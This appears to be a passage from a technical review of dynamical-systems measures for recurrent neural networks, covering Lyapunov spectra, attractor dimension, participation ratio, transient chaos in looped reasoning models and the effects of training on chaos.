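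The difference between currents and rates comes from the saturation of tanh. At very strong coupling the rate of a unit is almost always close to 1 or −1, so it is little more than the sign of the current. Taking the signs of two weakly correlated, normally distributed signals multiplies their correlation by 2/π, or about 0.64. For a network of 1,000 units, the formula for PR in terms of r² gives typical correlations of about 0.125 between currents (PR of 6.02%) and about 0.083 between rates (PR of 12.6%). The ratio is 0.67, slightly more than 0.64, probably because units also drive each other, so their currents are not exactly jointly normal.

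Near the onset of chaos, the two measures behave more alike. Clark and colleagues found that the participation ratio is approximately (g − 1)³N/4.27 for both currents and rates. The largest Lyapunov exponent there is about (g − 1)²/2, and inserting this into the semicircle estimate from the previous section gives an attractor dimension of about 0.46 (g − 1)³N. If the conjecture behind that estimate is right, the attractor dimension is about twice the participation ratio, and both are proportional to (g − 1)³N.

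The attractor dimension and the participation ratio are both much smaller than the number of directions in which the silent state is unstable, which is about 0.6 (g − 1)^(3/2) N. For 100,000 units at g = 1.1, these formulas give about 1,900 unstable directions, an attractor dimension of 46 and a participation ratio of 23. These figures are rough because the formulas are exact only as g approaches 1. At g = 1.2, for example, the formula for the largest exponent gives 0.02, but the true value is 0.0119. Clark and colleagues infer that the unstable directions contribute very unevenly to the chaotic activity. In their simulations at g = 5, most of the variance lay along the directions that are most unstable at the silent state.

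Clark (2026) plots the attractor dimension and both participation ratios together, for continuous time and for time steps δ of 0.25 and 0.5. The predicted participation ratios closely match simulations of 16,384 units. Both ratios rise with g over the whole range at every time step, but the attractor dimension at δ = 0.5 peaks near g = 10. Beyond that peak, ranking two such networks by participation ratio would reverse their order by attractor dimension.

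According to a theoretical result that Clark cites, the covariance matrix of chaotic activity in a large network is the same as that of a linear network with the same connections, driven by independent noise in each unit. The two networks therefore have the same participation ratio, and PCA would find the same variances in both. But the linear network is stable, so two copies that start in different states and receive the same noise converge, while two copies of the chaotic network diverge even from almost identical states. No number calculated from the covariance matrix can distinguish the two networks. That requires information about how the activity changes over time or about its higher-order statistics.

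### Spiking networks

The largest reported gap between the two measures comes from networks of spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses rather than by continuously varying rates. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) varied how steeply the neurons' voltage rises at the start of a spike, a property they call rapidness. They adjusted the external current to keep the average firing rate constant.

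Their neuron model has an exact solution between spikes, so the simulation can jump from one spike to the next without time steps. For each spike, they calculated the Jacobian that carries a small disturbance to just after the next spike. They then used the QR algorithm to compute the full Lyapunov spectrum. They took the Kaplan-Yorke dimension as an upper estimate of the attractor dimension and the number of positive exponents as a lower estimate.

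For comparison, they estimated a dimension from pairwise correlations, as an experimenter would. They divided time into 20-millisecond bins, counted each neuron's spikes in every bin and correlated the counts of every pair of neurons. To reduce sampling error, they averaged the correlation matrix over 100 runs of the same network, each starting from a different state and lasting 1,000 simulated seconds. They computed the participation ratio of this matrix and the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. As a control, they repeated the correlation analysis on spike trains with the same number of spikes at random times.

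Increasing the rapidness reduced the attractor dimension by orders of magnitude, and the lower estimate fell too. A neuron that spikes abruptly spends very little time in the unstable part of its voltage range, where a small difference in input has a large effect. Fewer neurons can therefore amplify disturbances at any moment, and fewer Lyapunov exponents are positive. Correlations between spike counts stayed weak throughout, and the dimension estimated from them hardly changed. According to the paper, this estimate "vastly overestimates the attractor dimension". The distributions of firing rates and of spiking irregularity also barely changed.

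Above a critical rapidness, which increases with network size, the chaos disappears and the network eventually settles into a periodic orbit, which has an attractor dimension of 1. Like the sequence of 100 units, the activity repeats, even though thousands of neurons fire in an order that looks irregular, with almost no correlation between any two of them.

Some of the gap could come from the data rather than the measure, because the Lyapunov spectrum describes the neurons' voltages and the correlations describe spike counts. At one spike per second, about 98% of the 20-millisecond bins are empty, so the counts leave out most of what the voltages contain. Engelken and colleagues varied the length of the bins and found that the estimates depended little on it. Computing the participation ratio from the voltages would show how much of the overestimate remains when both measures use the same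 variables. Experiments would still face the same overestimate, since most large recordings of neurons consist of spikes or something coarser.

### What each number is useful for

Jazayeri and Ostojic suggest that the intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the activity encodes, and the embedding dimension how the network processes them. Suppose a linear readout has to produce a repeating output. If the activity follows a plain circle, with one harmonic, the readout can only produce a sine wave, and its weights set the wave's height and timing. If the activity follows the loop with ten harmonics, the readout has 20 weights and can produce any waveform made of those harmonics, such as a close approximation to a single sharp pulse. Both networks have one intrinsic variable, the position in the cycle, but the loop's curved path through 20 dimensions makes many functions of that variable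 available to a linear readout.

Mato and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in the brain. High-dimensional activity lets a simple linear readout produce many different responses, while highly specialised neurons have low-dimensional activity that generalises better to new situations.

Weighting by variance makes sense for this purpose because real activity is noisy. A readout needs a weight ten times larger to get the same output size from a short side of the stretched cube as from the long side, and this also makes the noise ten times larger. If the noise is about as large as the variation along the short sides, only the long side is easy to read, and a participation ratio of 1.44 is a fair description. Without noise, a readout could use all 21 directions equally well.

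The attractor dimension is more useful than the dimension of recorded activity for deciding how many variables a simplified model of the network needs. One variable is enough for the loop if the model can use a nonlinear function to convert it back into the units' activity. A linear reduction would need 20. The dimension of a chaotic attractor is usually not a whole number, and a model needs at least that many variables, rounded up, to contain the attractor.

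The participation ratio can also reflect what drives a network instead of the network's own motion. Mato and colleagues studied nonlinear networks whose noise changes so slowly that the network settles to an equilibrium before the noise changes much. At any time the network is at rest and its attractor dimension is 0, but the resting states for different values of the noise spread out in many directions, and the participation ratio is a fixed fraction of N. A covariance matrix computed from a recording mixes variation caused by the drive with variation that the network generates itself.

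Researchers who estimate the intrinsic dimension from sampled states can use nearest-neighbour estimators instead of the correlation dimension. A popular one, TwoNN, finds the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sampled state to its closest and second-closest neighbours. If the states are spread evenly in d dimensions over that short range, the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds a value s with probability s⁻ᵈ, and the estimate from n states is

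d ≈ n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

TwoNN should estimate a dimension near 1 from a few hundred states sampled at random times on the ten-harmonic loop. For the 21-dimensional cube, both TwoNN and the correlation dimension would need far more data, because even among a million states, nearest neighbours would be more than half a side length apart.

Sampling times also affect the estimate. In a recording with short, regular time steps, the two states closest to any given state are often the ones just before and just after it, at almost equal distances. The ratio r₂/r₁ is then close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0, so the estimate is far too high whatever the attractor's dimension. Using only states that are well separated in time avoids this, but leaves fewer states from the same recording.

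## Networks with input, transients or several attractors

Lyapunov exponents describe the long-run motion of an undisturbed network on one attractor. Networks that compute something often don't meet these conditions, because their input may change at every step, they may produce an answer before they settle, or they may have several attractors. Researchers have adapted the exponents to each case, and the adapted versions need a different interpretation.

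### Exponents for a fixed input sequence

Hart (2024), in *Attractor reconstruction with reservoir computers*, writes a network with input as two systems joined in one direction:

d(n+1) = F(d(n)),

z(n+1) = G(d(n), z(n)).

The drive d produces the input, and the network's state z responds to it without affecting it. A tiny disturbance to z alone still follows v(n+1) = M(n) v(n), but M(n) contains only the partial derivatives of G with respect to z. The conditional exponents are the long-run growth rates of such disturbances. The QR algorithm computes them as before, as long as the disturbed and undisturbed networks receive the same input sequence.

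If all the conditional exponents are negative, two copies of the network that start close together and receive the same input converge. If copies that start far apart also converge, the network's state eventually depends only on the input's history. Physicists call this generalised synchronisation, because the network's state becomes a function of the state of the system that produces the input. An experimenter can test for it without computing a Jacobian by feeding the same input to two copies with different starting states and checking whether they converge.

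The theory of random dynamical systems covers networks driven by noise. It considers many copies of a network that start in different states and all receive the same fixed sequence of random input, which physicists call frozen noise. After a long time, the copies have a definite distribution over the state space at each moment, and this distribution moves as the input changes. If the largest conditional exponent is positive, the copies stay spread over a fractal set. If it is negative, they typically converge to a single moving point, called a random sink.

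When the input is random, the exponents do not depend on which sequence is drawn. The formulas for the entropy rate and the dimension are also better justified than in a network without input, because Ledrappier and Young's theorems apply to systems with random driving.

### How fluctuating input suppresses chaos

In their 2020 preprint, Engelken and colleagues added independent white noise to each unit of a 1,000-unit tanh network and computed the full spectrum for a range of noise strengths. Stronger noise steadily lowered the largest exponent, as Molgedey and colleagues had found in 1992 for discrete-time networks. The entropy rate and the attractor dimension also fell, and strong enough noise brought the entropy rate to zero. The exponents still averaged −1 per time constant, so the noise moved both ends of the spectrum towards −1.

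The noise weakens growth by pushing more units onto the flat parts of the tanh curve. It also makes the slopes change faster, which Wang and Dai's replay experiment showed weakens growth too. With extremely strong noise, nearly all the slopes are close to zero and only the leak remains, so every exponent approaches −1.

The activity can still look high-dimensional. In a network of 1,000 units, if independent noise dominates each unit's current, the currents are almost uncorrelated and their participation ratio is close to 1,000. The attractor dimension for that noise sequence is 0, because all copies of the network that receive the same noise follow the same path.

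Whether a lower entropy rate is an advantage depends on whether the starting state holds useful information. Engelken and colleagues note that a network must lose its dependence on the starting state to produce a reliable output for each input pattern. But if the starting state holds useful information, strong input prevents the dynamics from amplifying it enough for a readout to detect it.

Many networks send input to only some of their units. *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (2023) derives the largest conditional exponent when a proportion p of the units receives input. If p is large enough, the exponent falls steadily as the input grows stronger. Below a critical proportion, even very strong input cannot suppress the chaos. This critical proportion depends only on how strong the chaos is without input, although it seems at first to depend also on the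 strength and sparseness of the connections.

A rough calculation shows why there is a threshold. Very strong input saturates the units that receive it, so their columns of the Jacobian contain only the leak. The other (1 − p)N units still form a random network, with an effective coupling strength of at most g√(1 − p). If this is below 1, disturbances must die out. At g = 2, driving three quarters of the units is therefore enough. The true threshold should be lower, because the saturated units also send strong signals that saturate some of the others.

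### A network driven by the Lorenz system

A network's activity can be complex even when its dimension for a given input is 0. If the input comes from the Lorenz system and all the conditional exponents are negative, the network's state at each moment is a function of the Lorenz system's state. As the Lorenz system moves around its attractor, the network traces out an image of that attractor, which can be a faithful copy.

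We can measure the dimension of the image by treating the Lorenz system and the network as one system. Its spectrum contains the Lorenz exponents (0.906, 0 and −14.57), which stay the same because the network does not feed back to the Lorenz system, and the conditional exponents of the network. The Kaplan-Yorke formula then gives the following values.

| Slowest conditional exponents of the network | Dimension of drive and network together | Dimension for a given input |
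|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2.06 | 0 |
| −3.7 | 2.24 | 0 |
| −1 | 2.91 | 0 |
| Two at −0.5 | 3.81 | 0 |
| Ten at −0.1 | 11.06 | 0 |

The rows for −20 and −1 match those for a single leaky unit with the same decay rates. In the last row, it takes ten slow exponents to cancel the drive's positive exponent of 0.906, so a network with ten slow directions has a dimension above 11 although its drive has only three variables. The entropy rate is 0.906 nats per time unit in every row because the network adds no positive exponents.

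The increase comes from memory. A leaky unit that receives a Lorenz variable u(t) has the value

z(t) = ∫ e^(−ηs) u(t − s) ds,

which is a sum over the past with weights that fade at the rate η. Take two Lorenz states whose distance is one millionth of the attractor's size, separated along the direction in which the system contracts. Backwards in time, the gap between them grows at the rate 14.57, so they were as far apart as the attractor allows about 0.95 time units earlier. A unit with η = 1 still gives that moment a weight of 0.39, and its value can therefore differ greatly between the two states. With η = 20, the weight is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ and the unit's values are almost equal.

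A slow network's state is thus still a function of the Lorenz state, but the function is not smooth, and the network's states form a more crumpled set than the Lorenz attractor. Hart reviews a proof of this for linear filters. The dimension rises if the network's slowest exponent is greater than the drive's exponent λⱼ₊₁, the first one to make the running sum of exponents negative. Hart compares it with λⱼ instead, which must be a slip, because λⱼ is 0 for the Lorenz system and no stable filter could then raise the dimension.

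The literature on filtered chaotic signals supports these values. Badii and Politi predicted the increase in dimension, and experimenters confirmed it even with small, low-resolution samples. The entropy appeared not to change. *Filtering of nonlinear chaotic time-series with noise* derives conditions under which the dimension stays the same even when noise acts on the filter. Gröger and Hunt's results on one-way systems suggest that the values in the table could still be too high.

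Carroll (2019), in *Dimension of Reservoir Computers*, drove networks of 100 units with the Lorenz system and estimated their dimension in several ways. For a network whose slowest exponent is −3.7, the paper gives a Kaplan-Yorke dimension of 2.32, but the formula gives 2.24, as in the table. The published figure comes from dividing by the sum of the first three exponents, −2.8, instead of by the third exponent, −3.7.

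Carroll's networks received one Lorenz variable, x, and a trained readout had to produce another, z. When changing the scale of the connections raised the fractal dimension of the network's signals, the readout made larger errors on new input. Slow directions were therefore a disadvantage in this task, as they are for networks that must imitate the Lorenz system on their own. Hart notes that researchers often regard a slow response as an advantage because it gives the network memory, so the same rise in dimension could help in a task that depends on the distant past.

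### Finite-time exponents

The long-run exponents of a network that settles at a fixed point contain no information about how the network got there. For that, researchers use finite-time exponents,

λᵢ(T) = (1/T) ln ℓᵢ(T),

where ℓᵢ(T) is the length of the i-th longest axis after T steps of the ellipsoid that grows from a ball of radius 1 around a chosen starting state. Their values depend on the starting state, on T and, unlike those of long-run exponents, on the units of measurement.

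Much of the variation comes from saddle points, which are fixed points that attract the state in some directions and repel it in others. A state that arrives near a saddle with a small displacement ε along a repelling direction takes about ln(1/ε)/μ steps to leave, where μ is the rate at which disturbances grow in that direction. With μ = 0.05, that is 92 steps for ε = 0.01 and 184 for ε = 0.0001. Two states that arrive on opposite sides of the dividing line leave in opposite directions and may then take very different routes to the same final state.

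If a network's state passes many saddles, nearby trajectories can separate repeatedly before they converge, which is called transient chaos. The finite-time exponents are positive during the transient, although the long-run exponents are all negative and the attractor dimension is 0.

### Fractal basins in reasoning models

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) found transient chaos in neural networks that solve puzzles (*Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*). These networks, often called looped or recursive models, repeatedly apply the same block of layers to an internal state. Training makes the state approach a fixed point that encodes the solution. Researchers have observed that these models take longer on harder puzzles.

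The study's main experiments covered four models. Equilibrium Reasoners solved Sudoku puzzles, Fixed-Point Reasoning Models (FPRM) solved mazes, the Tiny Recursive Model solved visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, and Parcae, a language model with 140 million parameters, solved arithmetic puzzles from the game Countdown. Lai and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the maze and Countdown tests with other models.

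For each puzzle, they changed only the model's starting state. The Sudoku model's state consists of 97 × 512 = 49,664 numbers, so they chose a random two-dimensional slice through this space and started the model from each point of a 200 × 200 grid on it. They recorded the settling time, the number of loops until the model's decoded answer stops changing. The settling time varied smoothly across the slice on easy puzzles, but on hard ones it formed intricate patterns, many of them fractal, in which a tiny change to the starting state could greatly lengthen the settling time.

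Basin entropy measures how intricate such a pattern is. Lai and colleagues divided the slice into small boxes, calculated the entropy of the settling times in each box, and averaged over the boxes. A box where every starting point takes 10 loops has an entropy of 0, and one where half take 10 loops and half take 11 has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. In all four models, basin entropy rose with the average number of loops the model needed.

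Part of this correlation may come from the method, because both quantities are calculated from the same settling times, and these can vary more in a slice where their average is long. A comparison with independent difficulty ratings, which exist for the Sudoku puzzles and the mazes, would be a cleaner test. The result applies only to puzzles that the model settles consistently, because the analysis excluded slices where fewer than 90% of starts reached the model's final answer or more than 1% were still changing at the loop limit.

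A second measure, the uncertainty exponent α, describes how quickly the outcome becomes predictable as the starting state is known more precisely. The fraction of pairs of starts with different settling times is proportional to ε^α, where ε is the distance between them. If α were 0.2, halving this fraction would require knowing the starting state 32 times more precisely. The boundary between regions with different settling times has dimension 2 − α within the slice. This dimension describes the routes to the attractor, not the attractor itself, which is a point. In some models the boundaries became simpler at finer resolution, so they are not fractal at every scale.

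To locate the saddles, the study used the fast Lyapunov indicator, which astronomers developed to test the stability of asteroid orbits. For each starting point on the grid, the indicator is the greatest distance between the decoded states of that point and its neighbours before they converge on the solution, so it is a distance rather than a growth rate. It was high along the borders between different routes. The model also tended to change its candidate answer more often on puzzles with higher values.

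Decoding the state while it lingered near a saddle gave almost correct answers. In mazes these were dead ends, and in Sudoku they were grids with a repeated digit. This connects the dynamics to the task more directly than a correlation does, because it shows what the model was representing when it slowed down.

Lai and colleagues also followed the change while training a small looped model to solve systems of eight equations in eight unknowns modulo 3. Each system has 3⁸ = 6,561 candidate solutions. Early in training, the model had many stable fixed points, most of which were wrong answers. All its finite-time exponents were negative, and it settled smoothly on a nearby wrong answer. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers lost stability and became saddles. The model began to solve the problems, basin entropy jumped, and positive finite-time exponents appeared.

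The positive exponents came only from the harder unknowns, which require several steps of elimination. Unknowns that the model could find by direct substitution had negative exponents throughout. The model eventually settles at fixed points both before and after the change, so its attractor dimension is 0 each time. The long-run spectrum would not distinguish a model that gives wrong answers from one that solves the problem.

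Lai and colleagues conclude that hard problems inevitably cause such slowdowns in modern AI models. Their evidence supports this for puzzle-solving models whose internal state settles to a fixed answer, but it is much weaker for models that reason by writing text, which they did not test.

### Cycles and slow modes in looped models

Not every looped model reaches a fixed point. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four language models on 256 school mathematics problems and measured how far the internal state at each loop was from the state at the 128th loop. Huginn, Parcae and a modified version of Llama converged quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

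In the models that converged, each layer reached its own fixed point, so the state repeats the same cycle in every loop. Recording the state once per loop shows a fixed point, while recording it after every layer shows a cycle. The Lyapunov exponents per loop are the same in both cases, because starting the cycle at a different layer only changes the order of the Jacobians in the product, for example from AB to BA, and the eigenvalues stay the same.

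Blayney and colleagues attribute much of the stability to input injection, a design that feeds the original input back in at every loop. In their tests of randomly initialised 12-layer models, no design was stable without input injection and most were stable with it, although Ouro's way of normalising the state still prevented convergence. The linear part of the update partly explains this, because it leaves a disturbance unchanged without injection but usually shrinks it with injection. For the modified Llama, the largest eigenvalue of the linear part had a size of 0.48, so the linear part alone would roughly halve a disturbance at each loop, though this estimate leaves out the nonlinear parts of the update.

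Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied the last stage of convergence in two puzzle-solving models. Near a solution, the state of FPRM flips from side to side while the state of the other, HRM, spirals inwards. In both, one oscillating pattern decays more slowly than everything else and delays the whole state. If this pattern shrinks by a factor r per loop, the time needed to reduce the distance to a fraction δ is roughly

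ln(1/δ) / (−ln r).

Reducing the distance to the fixed point a thousandfold takes about 135 loops when r = 0.95 and 19 when r = 0.7. The long-run spectrum is informative here because the largest Lyapunov exponent at the fixed point is ln |r|. But this exponent depends only on the size of r, so it is the same for flipping, spiralling and steady decay at the same rate.

To test whether the slow pattern caused the delay, Park and Rusch waited until the state was close to the solution, removed the pattern once, and let the unmodified model continue. The model settled sooner, by about as much as predicted from the Jacobian, and gave the same answer. Suppressing FPRM's flipping throughout the run, including before the answer had stabilised, made performance worse. The oscillation therefore seems to help the model find the answer and to delay settling only after that.

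They then built a new model with a symmetry: rotating the phase of the part of the state that represents one token (a unit of the input, such as one Sudoku cell) does not affect the answer. Because of this symmetry, a disturbance that rotates one token's phase neither grows nor decays, which should add one zero exponent per token. If the other exponents are negative, the model's Kaplan-Yorke dimension on an 81-token Sudoku would be 81, all from directions that do not affect the answer.

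### A memory for three bits

A network that stores information usually needs more than one stable state. In a common test task for recurrent networks, the network has to remember three bits, each of which an input pulse can set to +1 or −1. The bits have eight possible combinations, so the network needs eight stable states.

Three copies of the one-unit network from the start of the report, with g = 2 and an added input b(n), can do this:

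x(n+1) = tanh(2x(n) + b(n)).

Without input, each unit rests at 0.96 or −0.96, so the three-unit network has eight resting states. In each state, all three exponents are −1.79 and the dimension is 0. A network of three units that follow the linear rule x(n+1) = 0.167 x(n) has the same exponents and dimension, but it has only one stable state and cannot store anything.

The long-run spectrum therefore does not show how many attractors a network has. To count them, a researcher has to start the network from many states, and may still miss some. If an attractor's basin contains 1% of the starting states, 100 random starts have a 37% chance of missing it. Even a complete count does not show what each attractor represents. The readout determines which three bits each state stands for, and changing the readout leaves the spectrum unchanged.

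The exponents also do not determine how large a pulse must be to change a stored bit. A single pulse switches a unit resting at −0.96 to the positive state if b is greater than about 1.92. A slightly smaller pulse leaves the unit on the negative side of the saddle at 0, and it returns to −0.96. The exponent of −1.79 describes only how the unit recovers from tiny disturbances to its resting state.

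Several attractors also complicate the interpretation of conditional exponents. If two copies of the memory store different bits and receive the same pulses, they remain different until each of those bits has received a pulse, although all their conditional exponents are negative throughout. This is possible because negative exponents guarantee only that nearby copies converge. In the random-input picture, the cloud of copies can collapse to as many as eight points instead of one, and its dimension is still 0.

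Engelken and colleagues report that trained rate networks often have several attractors. It is sensible to compute the spectrum separately for each attractor and to compare copies of the network that start from distant states.

### Stable chaos in spiking networks

Some networks of spiking neurons have only negative Lyapunov exponents but behave irregularly and are sensitive to disturbances that are not tiny. Researchers call this stable chaos. It occurs in networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, whose voltage decays towards rest, rises with input, and resets after it reaches a threshold and the neuron fires. Removing a single spike can send such a network onto a completely different path.

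*Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) explains this by dividing the state space into flux tubes. States in the same tube converge to the same trajectory, so small disturbances die out. A larger disturbance moves the state into another tube, and different tubes separate exponentially fast. The rate of separation, called the pseudo-Lyapunov exponent, is positive, unlike the true exponents.

To measure the tubes, researchers disturb the network by different amounts and record how often the disturbed and undisturbed trajectories separate. The probability is roughly

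P(ε) = 1 − exp(−ε/ε_ft),

where ε is the size of the disturbance and ε_ft is the average tube radius. A disturbance equal to the radius causes separation in 63% of cases, and one a tenth of that size in about 10%. In their study of spiking networks, Engelken and colleagues used this method on their neurons with adjustable rapidness. The tubes are absent at the critical rapidness and become wider as rapidness increases beyond it.

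Stability also depends on the network size N. *Transient chaotic dimensionality expansion by recurrent networks* (2020) notes that the distance to the edge of a tube shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the rate at which tubes separate grows in proportion to N in leaky integrate-and-fire networks. In a fixed network, a small enough disturbance stays within one tube and dies out, but a disturbance of fixed size crosses into another tube and grows once the network is large enough. Whether this kind of network is stable therefore depends on which limit we take first.

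The boundary between stable and ordinary chaos also depends on how neurons are coupled. *Stable chaos in fluctuation driven neural circuits* (2014) reports that networks with instantaneous pulses are always stable, but sufficiently broad pulses produce ordinary chaos. Larger networks needed narrower pulses to stay stable, so it was unclear whether the stable regime survives in very large networks with pulses of finite width. *Dynamics and computation in mixed networks containing neurons that accelerate towards spiking* (2018) reports that networks move smoothly from stability to chaos with more excitatory connections and longer synaptic currents.

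The disturbances that matter in a biological circuit are probably at least as large as one extra or missing spike. The negative exponents of a large network of this type describe far smaller disturbances, so the measured response to a single altered spike is a better guide to how reliably the circuit repeats its activity.

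## How training on a task changes the spectrum

Strongly coupled random networks are chaotic, so even slight noise makes their activity different on every trial. A network that has to give the same response each time must lose this sensitivity, at least while it performs the task. Researchers have measured Lyapunov exponents before and after training to see how much chaos training removes. They have also tried to use the exponents to predict how well a network will perform.

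### Stabilising one trajectory

Laje and Buonomano (2012), in *Complexity without chaos*, trained ten random rate networks of 800 units, with a coupling strength of 1.8 and a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Each trial started with a 50-millisecond input pulse, after which the network ran by itself. Before training, they recorded every unit's activity for two seconds after one particular pulse and used this recording as the training target. They then changed the recurrent weights with a least-squares method until each unit repeated its own recorded activity, even when the network began in a different state. They call this innate training because the network learns to repeat a pattern that it could already produce. A readout learns the output task afterwards.

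The largest exponent was estimated by running a slightly perturbed copy of each network beside the original and measuring how fast the two separated. The table gives the means and standard errors for the ten networks, in units of 1/second.

| Activity measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| After the trained pulse, in the trained two seconds | 7.12 ± 0.35 | 0.05 ± 0.45 |
| After a different pulse | 7.29 ± 0.45 | 3.05 ± 0.70 |
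| After the trained pulse, seconds 8 to 10 | | 2.75 ± 0.70 |
| After the different pulse, seconds 8 to 10 | | 2.27 ± 0.60 |

The first value is 0.071 per time constant, which is plausible because it lies between the values for very large random networks at g = 1.365 and g = 2.5. At that rate, a tiny disturbance grows about 1.5 million times larger over two seconds. After training, the disturbed and undisturbed copies of nine of the ten networks no longer separated during the trained period.

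The mean of 0.05 is too imprecise to prove stability. Its 95% interval runs from about −1.0 to 1.1 per second, so over two seconds a disturbance could shrink sevenfold or grow eightfold. Still, a stable trajectory should give a value near zero here, because the network receives no input after the pulse and the direction of motion therefore contributes an exponent of zero.

Tests with larger disturbances give stronger evidence of stability. With continuous noise in all 800 units, at up to about 0.7% of a unit's total incoming weight, the trained networks still reproduced the trained pattern almost perfectly, but they could not do the same for the untrained pattern that followed the other pulse. In another test, two readouts controlled the horizontal and vertical position of a pen, which wrote "Chaos" after one pulse and "Neuron" after another. An extra pulse in the middle of a word pushed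 the writing off course, but it recovered within a few hundred milliseconds. A Lyapunov exponent could not have predicted this recovery, because it describes only tiny disturbances.

Outside the trained period, eight of the ten networks were still chaotic and two had settled into cycles. Networks were more likely to settle into cycles if they started with a low exponent or were trained for longer. For the eight chaotic networks, the long-run spectrum would describe activity after the task ends. Only a finite-time exponent measured along the trained trajectory applies to the activity that the readout uses.

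Stability also depended on how the weights were arranged. Training raised the median absolute weight by only about 8%, from 0.136 to 0.147. When Laje and Buonomano shuffled the trained weights among the existing connections, the weight distribution stayed the same but the network lost its stability. A theory that uses only that distribution, like the one for random networks, therefore cannot predict the exponents of these trained networks.

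Innate training also improved performance on a task in which the readout had to produce a pulse at a fixed delay after the input. Networks with innate training managed delays about five times as long, on average, as networks trained with two other methods. One of these methods trained only the readout and fed its output back to the network, and the other changed recurrent weights according to the readout's error. A network with g = 1.5 learned a delay of 5 seconds (500 time constants) but failed to learn a delay of 6 seconds.

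### A network that produces a sine wave

Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic network with g = 1.5 to generate a sine wave without any input. The listed settings give it 200 units, although the text mentions 50. They used FORCE, a method that feeds the readout's output back into the network and rapidly corrects the readout weights as the network runs. The feedback amounts to an addition to the recurrent weights, so the Jacobian of the trained network is

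−I + (J + u wᵀ) D(t),

where J holds the random weights, w the readout weights, u the weights that carry the output back to the units, and D(t) the slopes of tanh.

After training, the largest exponent was zero, the entropy rate was zero and the attractor dimension was 1. Engelken and colleagues point out that this is expected for a network that runs without input, since training has stabilised every direction except the direction of motion. The weighted sum of the units followed a sine wave, but the individual units did not.

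Training added only a rank-one matrix, u wᵀ, to the random weights, but all the positive exponents disappeared. The fed-back sine wave probably suppressed the chaos as an external input can, since it reaches each unit in much the same way.

If a signal generator supplied the same sine wave in place of the feedback, the units could behave exactly as before, but the attractor dimension for that input would be 0 instead of 1, provided that all the conditional exponents are negative. The dimension of 1 therefore shows that the network generates the rhythm itself. It does not show that the output is correct, because the dimension would also be 1 if the output were a square wave, a sine wave of the wrong frequency, or a constant produced by a readout that ignores the oscillation.

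In a second experiment, Engelken and colleagues trained networks of 500 units to respond to an input pulse with an oscillation whose frequency changes over time. They compared three training methods:

- FORCE.
- Full-FORCE, which adjusts all the recurrent weights so that each unit matches a unit in a second "teacher" network.
- Backpropagation through time, the usual form of gradient descent for recurrent networks.

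Of the three training methods, full-FORCE produced the most negative largest exponent, and its later exponents fell towards −1/τ more quickly. Tiny disturbances therefore died out fastest in the networks it trained.

Vogt and colleagues instead write that full-FORCE and backpropagation through time gave the same maximum, minimum and mean exponents, and that full-FORCE differed only in having a much lower variance. The description from the group that ran the experiment is more reliable for the maximum. The mean could hardly differ, because in these networks it equals −1/τ plus a small term from the units' connections to themselves. The mean exponent of a leaky continuous-time network therefore gives very little information about what the network has learned.

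The comparison covers one task, and a more negative exponent does not necessarily mean a better output.

### When training crosses from chaos to stability

In 2012, Laje and Buonomano wrote that nobody could explain why some trajectories of such networks are stable and others are not. Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, offers a theory for a much simpler case, a large random tanh network that learns to hold its output constant. As in FORCE, the output feeds back to all units through fixed random weights. Each readout weight changes slowly, at a rate proportional to the current error and to its unit's activity.

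Learning is inefficient at first in this model. The readout weights are a sum of past activity patterns, each multiplied by the error at that time, so the output is large only if the current pattern resembles the past ones. Chaotic activity soon stops resembling its past. Once there is some output, however, the feedback gives each unit a nearly constant extra current, so the activity keeps a component that does not fade and that learning can build on.

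The theory predicts the output at which the chaos ends. Let y be the output divided by √N, and u the variance of the units' currents once the activity has stopped fluctuating. In the units that Vaidya uses, the extra currents have variance y², and the two conditions at the transition are

u = g² ⟨tanh²(√u z)⟩ + y²,

1 = g² ⟨d²⟩.

Here z is a standard normal random variable, d is the slope of tanh at √u z, and angle brackets denote an average over z. In the first equation, the currents come from the other units and from the feedback. The second equation sets the largest exponent for frozen slopes, −1 + g√⟨d²⟩, to zero.

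For g = 1.3, Vaidya finds that the transition occurs at y = 0.2, and solving the two equations numerically confirms this. The second equation gives u ≈ 0.50, of which the random connections supply about 0.46 and the feedback about 0.04, so y ≈ 0.2. The feedback therefore needs to supply less than a tenth of the currents' variance to stop the chaos. At g = 1.5, the same equations give y ≈ 0.43, and the feedback's share of the variance rises to about a sixth.

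The critical output does not depend on the learning rate, but the time the network takes to reach it does. Vaidya reports that the predicted output over the course of training agrees quantitatively with simulations. Clark and others had earlier found a similar transition by setting the feedback strength by hand and examining the final state, whereas in the new theory learning changes the feedback strength.

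The equations depend on the task only through the size of the output. At g = 1.3, a network with a target of 0.1 should reach it while still chaotic, whereas one with a target of 0.5 should become stable before reaching it. An untrained network receiving constant random external currents of the same variance would meet the same two conditions, so the transition is not evidence of learning. Laje and Buonomano's networks would need a different theory, because their trained trajectories keep changing and training altered their recurrent weights in a structured way.

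Mastrovito and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to chaos separates learning regimes and relates to measure of consciousness in recurrent neural networks*, varied the coupling strength before training. In networks that started out stable, training substantially changed the internal activity to suit the task (rich learning). Networks that started out chaotic changed less and relied more on their existing activity (lazy learning). Training moved both kinds of network closer to the boundary between stability and chaos. The initial coupling strength thus seems to affect how a network learns as well as how stable it is.

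### Which features of the spectrum track loss

How much training improves a network depends on settings such as the learning rate. Vogt and colleagues studied LSTMs on two tasks to see whether a trained network's spectrum reflects its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on data held back from training.

In the first task, Vogt and colleagues trained 60 networks of 512 units to predict the next character of *War and Peace*. Each network had a random combination of learning rate and dropout, the fraction of units that training temporarily switches off. They expected that a network needs one slow direction to carry information across many characters, and networks whose largest exponent was closer to zero did tend to have lower loss.

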